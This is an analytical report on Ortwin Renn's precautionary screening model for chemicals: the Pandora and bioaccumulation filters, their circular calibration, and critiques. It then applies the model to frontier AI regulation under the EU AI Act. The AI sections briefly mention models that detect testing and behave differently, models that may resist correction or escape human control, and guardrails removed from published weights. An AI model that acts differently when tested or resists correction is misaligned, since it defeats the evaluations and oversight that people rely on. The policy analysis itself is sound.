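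A chemical with a half-life of 60 days and a range of 5,000 km gets a red from the Pandora filter, because its half-life is graded high and its range medium. With a half-life of 30 days and the same range, both grades are medium and the chemical gets a yellow. But if this second chemical also dissolves 100,000 times more readily in octanol than in water, the bioaccumulation filter marks it red, and one red is enough to stop it. Renn and colleagues would exempt only a few cases, such as life-saving medicines and some industrial intermediates that factories keep under extreme safety standards. Chemicals with no red still go through the normal risk assessment, even if both filters mark them green.

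The team ran 79 compounds through the filters. Thirty-five were the organic chemicals that American industry produces in the largest volumes, which served as examples of substances that pose no large-scale environmental threat. The other 44 came from three international agreements: the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases and the Stockholm Convention on persistent organic pollutants. All 44 got at least one red. None of the high-volume chemicals got a red; 30 of the 35 (86%) passed with two greens, and the other five got one or two yellows.

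The team got this apparently perfect score on the same 79 compounds it had used to set the limits. A computer search looked for the values that best separated the two groups. Müller-Herold, Morosini and Schucht (2005) state the aim in *Choosing Chemicals for Precautionary Regulation*, which was to catch as many regulated chemicals as possible while letting through the economically important ones. Because the search could adjust eight limits, success on those compounds is weak evidence of how the filters would treat a new one.

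The persistent pollutants and the high-volume chemicals separate completely on a plot of half-life against fat solubility, while some of them overlap slightly on the Pandora plot. But even the complete separation is partly circular. Renn and colleagues mention that regulators had long used persistence and bioaccumulation to assess chemicals, so chemicals regulated by treaty would be expected to score high on both.

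Müller-Herold and colleagues also applied the filters to chemicals outside the reference groups as a demonstration, and they call the approach a starting point. A proper test of prediction would set the limits using only chemicals that governments had regulated by a certain date, then check whether the filters identify those regulated later.

The trial also covers only part of the first of the four screening questions. A potent carcinogen that lasts a week, travels 300 km and has little affinity for fat would get two greens, because neither filter measures toxicity. A long-lived, far-travelling compound that nobody has shown to be harmful would get a red, because its persistence is certain and it therefore counts as "definitely serious". Officials thus make the precautionary judgment before a chemical gets its colour, when they decide that persistence and range are reason enough to stop it.

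The filters would at least be cheap to apply. Renn and colleagues imagine chemists running a molecule through them while it exists only on paper, before anyone has made or invested in it. The chemists would have to rely on estimated properties, and errors in those estimates matter near a limit. If a half-life is estimated at 50 days but could be wrong by a factor of two, the true value could be anywhere from 25 to 100 days. At a range of 5,000 km, the molecule could then be either yellow or red.

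### Objections to the model

Officials can hardly tell whether a threat is uncertain without knowing a good deal about it, which they would normally learn from an assessment. According to *Role of the precautionary principle in the EU risk assessment process* (2003), EU regulators of industrial chemicals had invoked precaution mainly because their risk assessments, or the data behind them, proved too uncertain. They had done the assessments first, as the Commission's guidelines require. Renn and colleagues partly accept the point, since they call screening a sort of preliminary risk assessment and admit that its questions overlap.

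Some signs of uncertainty, such as a product's lack of precedent, are easy to see before any toxicology study. Screening is less likely to catch a familiar product with an unsuspected effect. Officials would answer "no" to all four questions and pass it to agency staff for a standard assessment, which carries a presumption of approval and has the fewest people examining the product of any route. They could still transfer it later, but only if someone noticed the problem.

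Officials also keep wide discretion. The chemical filters supply the measurable conditions that the team wanted, but the questions about complexity and ambiguity don't. They don't define how many people must be exposed before a threat is large, or how much press coverage counts as amplification. Two regulators could easily disagree, and a rival firm or a campaign group could stir up enough protest to push a product onto a slower route.

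Renn and colleagues answer that stakeholders can help choose the goals and significance levels used in screening, and that the oversight function keeps the criteria under review. Officials would still have discretion, but they would have to exercise more of it in public and before they knew which product it would affect. This improves on deciding case by case, but it evidently did not satisfy Renn completely, since the Tokyo slides still list as an open question who may use discretionary power and to what extent.

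The team also admits that deliberation is slow. Involving more people lengthens the process, makes it harder for outsiders to follow and often makes it somewhat less consistent. The model therefore adds people only when they are likely to improve the decision or when fairness requires it, and leaves routine risks to agency staff. In *Inclusive Risk Governance*, Renn and Schweizer (2008) add that agreement becomes harder as the number of viewpoints grows, and that some participants may benefit if the talks collapse.

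American experience gives further reason for doubt. Renn and colleagues suggest negotiated rulemaking as one tool for precautionary appraisal. In this method, an agency and interest groups try to agree on a rule before the agency issues it. Coglianese (1997), in *Assessing Consensus*, found that the US Environmental Protection Agency's negotiated rules ended up in court more often than its rules overall. Other scholars defend the method, saying that participants value it and that it works well in suitable cases.

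In *Is Consensus an Appropriate Basis for Regulatory Policy?*, Coglianese argues that seeking consensus not only takes extra time and money but also leads negotiators to favour easy problems over important ones, settle for vague wording and accept the lowest common denominator. Coglianese also objects that officials become negotiating partners when they should be accountable for the decision. This objection applies less to the 2004 model, which leaves the decision to the management stage. The others apply directly to the proposal that stakeholders should agree on a safety margin. A regulator could reduce the harm from delay by setting provisional limits while the talks continue, as the Commission's guidelines allow.

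Renn's case for accepting the delay rests partly on public support. At the European Parliament in October 2003, Renn described German research in which members of the public had to decide how to dispose of waste. Once they understood the issues and had to make the trade-offs themselves, they reached the same decisions as their elected representatives. Renn concluded that politicians should trust citizens. But if the decisions were the same, the benefit of deliberation must have been that people were more willing to accept them. That benefit may justify a delay of several months in a dispute over a waste site, but less delay during an epidemic.

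### Influence on EU regulation

The team presented its results to potential users at a conference in Brussels in February 2003, and AllChemE, an alliance of European chemistry and chemical engineering bodies, organised Renn's talk at the Parliament. Policymakers therefore heard about the model, but these events don't establish that they adopted it.

REACH, the EU law on the registration, evaluation and authorisation of chemicals, is the most plausible place to look for the model's influence. Todt and Luján (2014), in *Analyzing Precautionary Regulation*, describe several features of the law that resemble the model. REACH provides for the testing of many chemicals that were already on sale but had never been tested. Manufacturers bear the burden of proof for some potentially dangerous substances. Scientists also sort chemicals by warning signs such as molecular structure, persistence, mobility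 and bioaccumulation, before anyone has shown that a chemical does harm.

Todt and Luján do not trace any of this to Renn's project, and there are simpler explanations. Scheringer, Böschen and Hungerbühler (2006), in *Will We Know More or Less about Chemical Risks under REACH?*, note that regulators needed a practical way to evaluate the large number of existing chemicals, and that there was a political intention to make precaution the guiding principle. Either could have led officials to sort chemicals by their properties without using the model.

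Todt and Luján report that the European authorities see the precautionary part of REACH as identifying harmful substances one at a time and replacing them. Some critics want the law to promote abandoning whole classes of chemicals that persist or accumulate, whether or not they are toxic. The team's filters are closer to the critics' position, since a chemical can get a red rating without any evidence of toxicity.

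Renn's slides on REACH describe a law that covers new and old chemicals, characterises them by their hazards, requires full reporting and gives agencies discretionary power. The limits they list include a focus on high-volume chemicals, a right of appeal and shortcuts for well-known substances. The slides do not attribute any of this to the 2006 model. The focus on volume even conflicts with the chemicals test, which used high-volume chemicals as the standard of harmlessness.

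Dreyer and Renn extended the approach to food safety in a book they edited in 2009, but a proposal by the model's creators is not evidence that regulators adopted it.

The 2006 article's academic influence is easier to document. Luján and Todt list it among the classifications they considered when building their own. *Precautionary principle decision making under uncertainty*, a 2019 policy brief, adapts its general framework for using the principle from Stirling's 2016 work.

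## Applying the argument to AI

Renn has published little on AI and does not appear to have applied the model of screening, appraisal and management to it. Two colleagues, Marion Dreyer and Pia-Johanna Schweizer, took part in an EU project that examined precaution for one kind of medical AI. Applying the model to the most capable AI systems therefore means extrapolating from work on chemicals, crops and hospitals.

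### What Renn has said about AI

The main text is a five-page chapter by Schweizer and Renn in a collection on responsibility for AI from the Berlin-Brandenburg Academy of Sciences (BBAW 2021). It is about using AI to find other risks, specifically emerging ones, which are so new that scientists can hardly estimate their probability or the damage they might do. The early signs are weak and scattered, and software can search far more data for them than people can. But software learns from examples, and there are very few examples of new risks, so many of the patterns it finds will be coincidences.

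Schweizer and Renn therefore want people to decide what counts as a signal, and "red teams" to challenge the assumptions behind the models. They also want people to make the ethical judgments, with stakeholders and citizens deliberating about opportunities and risks. They argued that only humans could so far invent a hypothesis to explain a surprising observation. That claim is now outdated, since AI systems produce original hypotheses and proofs. But the case for leaving value judgments to people doesn't depend on that claim.

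Renn's other statements are less substantial. The one-page editorial *KI und Arbeitsschutz* (2023) is about AI and workplace safety, and its subtitle describes it as a sober assessment of the opportunities and risks. In the slides for a June 2025 lecture, *Gefühlte Angst oder echte Bedrohung*, Renn listed systemic risks, meaning those that can cascade across borders and sectors. The list included climate change, corruption and political polarisation, but not AI. The lecture was about how people perceive crises, so the omission doesn't show that Renn thinks AI is harmless. In an interview with Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR), Renn said that the right instruments for systemic risks were still missing. If AI is a systemic risk, Renn might doubt that the model is enough for it.

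### The RECIPES study of medical AI

The EU project RECIPES ran from January 2019 to June 2022 and studied how to reconcile precaution with innovation. Dreyer co-edited its final advice to policymakers, and Schweizer co-wrote it. The project's AI case study, by Tijs Sikma of the Rathenau Institute in the Netherlands, deals with clinical decision support systems. These programs warn doctors about drug interactions, for example, or suggest a treatment.

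Sikma asked whether the precautionary principle applies to such systems and what it would require. The RECIPES case studies drew on interviews and published research, and this one analyses arguments and gaps in knowledge rather than testing a particular program. According to the RECIPES factsheet, the effects of these systems and their probability are highly uncertain, for three reasons. The software may behave unpredictably, especially if it finds patterns in unlabelled data. Hospitals are also unpredictable. People disagree about what makes a medical decision good, since it should respect a patient's privacy and dignity as well as be accurate.

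In Renn's terms, the disagreement about good decisions is ambiguity, and more research would not remove it. Some of the other dangers also involve little uncertainty. The Rathenau Institute's *The precautionary principle and clinical decision support systems in healthcare* describes an American algorithm that predicted which patients would need extra care. Because Black patients used less health care and so cost less, the algorithm gave priority to white patients who were equally ill. Researchers could measure this bias by comparing equally ill patients. A hospital that knows about the bias should correct the algorithm, and does not need the precautionary principle to justify doing so.

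Sikma recommends precaution for only some of these systems, because a faulty program that advises on a pandemic could do far more damage than one that helps with paperwork. Regulators might limit the procedures in which doctors use a system, or require human oversight of important decisions. The Rathenau Institute adds that a temporary ban may be logical in some cases, and that developers should build in transparency and involve medical staff early. Most of this would fit Renn's precaution-based strategy, which limits exposure while people learn.

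The project's general advice departs further from Renn. In *Guidance on the application of the precautionary principle in the EU*, Oldervoll, Asenova and colleagues (2022) want precaution to shape how experts frame and assess a risk, as Stirling does. They regard the principle's open-endedness as arguably its core strength, whereas Renn and colleagues had set out in 2001 to make it predictable. The project stays closer to Renn on participation. At its final conference, Schweizer (2022), in *Precaution and Participation in Risk Governance*, presented much the same escalator as Renn had in Tokyo.

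### Screening a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, able to write software, answer scientific questions and act as an agent on a computer. Neither Renn nor the RECIPES researchers have applied the four screening questions to one, so the answers here are extrapolated from the 2004 paper.

*Is it definitely serious?* The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives officials a long list of possible harms, including help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control and models that copy themselves. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) draws on 86 documents from the academic literature to identify 13 categories of risk and 50 sources that contribute to them. But the reviewers deliberately did not judge whether any of the risks was plausible, so the length of the list is not evidence that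 they are serious. For most of these harms the answer is "not definitely". It becomes "yes" for a particular ability once testers have shown that a model has it, for instance if the model reliably guides a novice through making a nerve agent.

*Is it scientifically uncertain?* The question covers theory, novelty and data, and frontier models raise uncertainty in all three. No accepted theory predicts which abilities the next model will have, or whether training will give it the aims its developers intended. There is also no record of similar systems escaping control, so no one can calculate a frequency.

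Experts also disagree. Interspaces' *AI Risk and Safety Landscape* (2026), a podcast episode with Benjamin Paaßen, Elizabeth Herbert and Olle Häggström, describes "fierce disagreement" about which AI risks to consider and which remedies would work. The dispute over remedies is clearly about facts, but the dispute over which risks deserve attention may come from different values. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, told Handelsblatt (2026) that he had once expected researchers to find safety methods with real guarantees as the risks became visible. He said he changed his mind during a sabbatical between 2012 and 2014. Such testimony supports a "yes", but the missing theory is better evidence, since experts can disagree because some are wrong or have money at stake.

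AI meets the criterion of being complex or large in scale, because thousands of firms may build products on one model, and a fault in that model can reach all of them.

*Is it ambiguous?* Renn co-leads *TechnikRadar*, acatech's annual survey of German attitudes to technology. In *TechnikRadar 2025* (2025), 2,003 respondents rated both the benefits and the risks of AI above the middle of the scale, and worry about losing control or autonomy recurred in their answers. *TechnikRadar 2026* (2026) found that Germans accept AI as a tool but not as a decision-maker. It also found that 55% wanted citizens to have more say over contested technologies, while 38% wanted scientists and other experts to take the lead and 9% wanted technology companies to. These results are enough for a "yes" in Germany, but the surveys don't cover other countries.

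A frontier model would thus qualify for several routes at once. Renn and colleagues let officials send different aspects of a threat down different routes, which might look like this:

| Aspect of the model | Main difficulty | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Proven ability to guide a novice in making a nerve agent | Serious and certain | Presumption of prevention |
| Possible loss of human control | Uncertainty | Precautionary appraisal |
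| One fault spreading through many products | Complexity | Extended risk assessment |
| Whether software should decide who receives welfare payments | Ambiguity | Discursive process |
| Errors in transcribing clear speech | None of these | Standard risk assessment |

Sorting the risks is useful because public arguments about "AI risk" often treat them as one. A person who doubts that AI will escape control may still want a say in whether it decides welfare claims. But sorting them would also put a single product through five procedures, and the company's engineers might change the product before any of them finished.

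### Whether releasing the weights is irreversible

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. Some developers keep them private and let customers use the model over the internet. Others publish them for anyone to download. If a developer discovers after releasing a private model that it helps people make weapons, the developer can block the requests or switch the model off. If it has published the weights, it can't recall the copies, and users can retrain the model to remove the safeguards. The AI Act's list of factors that influence systemic risk includes the way a developer releases a model and the potential to remove its guardrails.

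Klinke and Renn's criterion, however, is whether the earlier state could be restored after the damage. By that definition, publishing weights is not irreversible in itself, because if people only ever use the model to write essays, there is nothing to restore. But the release is irrevocable, so any damage it makes possible will be harder to stop. This fits the reading in which irreversibility can stand in for unknown severity, and regulators ask whether anyone could recall a substance. On that reading, published weights score about as badly as anything can, because unlike a persistent chemical, they do not break down at all.

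The precautionary argument for withholding a model's weights applies to the abilities the model adds to those already available. If equally capable weights are on the internet, withholding another set protects hardly anyone and deprives researchers of a model they could study. A developer could offer a model privately for six months, let outsiders test it and then publish the weights if nothing alarming emerged. This would delay open access by six months, but the developer could still withdraw the model during that time. That option depends on the developer's security, because stolen weights cannot be recalled.

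### Where the comparison with chemicals fails

Renn and colleagues could build filters for chemicals because a molecule's half-life and affinity for fat are stable enough that a chemist can estimate them once and use the figures for decades. AI models have no such fixed properties. A model that fails a hacking test may pass it a month later because someone has given it better instructions, a web browser or a few days of further training. Under the AI Act, a model's autonomy and access to tools also affect the risk, and both can change after release. A green rating would therefore describe the model only as it was set up for testing.

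Even unchanged software can perform differently in a new place. According to another chapter in the BBAW volume, small differences in patients or scans can cause errors in a diagnostic system that worked well where developers trained it. Some AI models can also detect that they are being tested and behave differently, unlike a molecule in a laboratory test.

A deeper problem is how to set the limits. The chemicals team could compare regulated compounds with harmless ones, but nobody has a comparable set of AI models, with some known to have caused catastrophes and others known to be safe. Any limit on an AI model's abilities is therefore a judgment that regulators can't check against past cases, even in the circular way that the chemicals team did.

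Part of the method carries over to AI. Even without knowing what harm a model might eventually cause, regulators can look for warning signs, such as whether it can act without supervision and whether its developer can withdraw it. They would have to repeat the screening whenever a developer added a tool or trained the model further, much as inspectors check an aircraft after each modification.

### Three positions on regulation

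The AI Act is the most developed attempt to regulate AI by degrees of risk. According to the DGUV, Germany's statutory accident insurance association, the Act bans applications with an unacceptable risk, imposes special requirements on high-risk ones and little more than transparency requirements on low-risk ones. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, which sounds like Renn's risk-based strategy.

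The Act treats general-purpose models differently. As adopted, it presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, though it can contest the presumption. This is precaution based on a measurable warning sign, much like stopping a chemical because it lasts too long in the environment. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate such models itself, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

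The best argument for the Act is that it regulates now, without waiting for agreement about catastrophe, and gives developers a definite rule to contest. But the amount of computing used to train a model is only an indirect measure of what it can do. Suppose better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year. Three years later, a developer could match a model trained at the threshold with an eighth of the computing, and the presumption would not apply to the new model. The Commission can designate models below the threshold individually, but someone must notice them first. An order to withdraw a model also has little effect on weights that people have already downloaded.

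Supporters of a prohibition think this is too late for the most dangerous systems. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported developing it. Russell signed the statement. The two conditions match Renn's categories fairly well, since scientific consensus would address uncertainty and public support would address ambiguity.

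Their strongest argument is that regulators normally learn from mistakes, but might not get the chance with a system that can resist correction. Renn makes the general point in his 2025 slides, without mentioning AI, that trial and error is unsuitable for risks with tipping points. Even Klinke and Renn's small, closely monitored trials depend on someone being able to end them, so a laboratory test of a superintelligent system that no one could stop would not be small.

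The proposal still goes beyond what Renn and colleagues recommend, since they presume prevention only for threats that are both serious and certain. Under their approach, superintelligence would go to precautionary appraisal, which could result in a ban. The statement also leaves open how much agreement counts as consensus, so a few dissenters could prolong the ban or a sympathetic committee could end it. Scientists might also need to study very capable systems to learn how to control them, and the ban could prevent this research if governments set the capability threshold too low.

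Critics of precaution argue that it forfeits benefits and moves development elsewhere. The Ecologic Institute's *Nine Case Studies on the Application of the Precautionary Principle* describes them as believing that "precautionism" stifles innovation and hinders competition. With AI, the lost benefits could be very large. If a diagnostic system would prevent 2,000 deaths a year, a two-year delay would result in 4,000 preventable deaths, and the victims would never know that the system could have saved them. The same argument is made about delayed medicines, and it is equally strong for AI.

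The argument about moving elsewhere is stronger for AI than for most products. A country can keep a banned food additive off its own shelves, but it gains little from banning superintelligence if another country builds it, because a loss of control would not stop at the border. If five equally advanced developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 4.9%. If one country stops its developer, this falls to about 3.9%, but it may not fall at all if the engineers move to the other four.

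RECIPES compared nine cases, including medical AI, and found some evidence, contrary to the critics, that precaution had positive effects on innovation. But the project set out to reconcile precaution with innovation, and case studies can't show how much innovation would have occurred without precaution. A better reply to the critics is that the risk of relocation favours an international agreement over a national one, and that hospitals can have good diagnostic software without anyone building superintelligence. That reply is weaker if the same research leads to both, or if governments can't verify what their rivals are doing.

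### Where they disagree

The three positions differ partly over whether anyone can estimate the probability of a catastrophe, but it is more useful to ask how far a given policy would reduce it. Suppose people would lose 1% of everything they stand to gain from AI through a five-year delay, and all of it in a catastrophe. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than one percentage point. Someone who puts that chance at 20% and expects five years of research to halve it should support the delay, while someone who puts it at 0.1% should not. But a person who accepts the 20% may still oppose the delay if they expect foreign rivals to carry on regardless, because it would then do little to reduce the danger.

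Supporters of the ban would also make developers demonstrate safety before building, whereas critics want regulators to show that harm is likely before restricting anything. Under the AI Act, developers of the largest models must assess the risks, but they do not need a licence before release. Precautionary appraisal is closer to the ban because those who want to go ahead must persuade the others, though a reasonable case may be enough.

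Nobody can prove that a general-purpose model will never do harm, so requiring such proof amounts to a permanent ban. But if regulators bear the burden of proof, the evidence they need may stay confidential, as it did with the hormone MGA. AI developers know more about their models than any official does. Requiring them to run agreed tests and hand over the results would give regulators evidence without making developers prove that their models are harmless.

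Speed is the hardest problem for Renn's approach. If a panel of stakeholders spent two years on the risks of one AI model, few people would still be using that model when the panel reported. RECIPES took three and a half years and ended five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Rathenau Institute's article opens with a doctor asking a laptop aloud how to treat an accident victim, and describes the scene as not yet a reality. Doctors can now put such questions to a general-purpose chatbot.

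Values change more slowly than software. The TechnikRadar surveys found that Germans' basic attitudes to technology had stayed largely stable since 2017, through a pandemic and the arrival of generative AI. General attitudes to technology differ from opinions about particular uses of AI, but their stability suggests that citizens could usefully deliberate in advance about which decisions software should never make and how much delay they would accept for extra safety. Technical staff could then test each new model against those answers and impose provisional limits within weeks. Citizens would have a say before release, although they could not foresee every ability a model might have.
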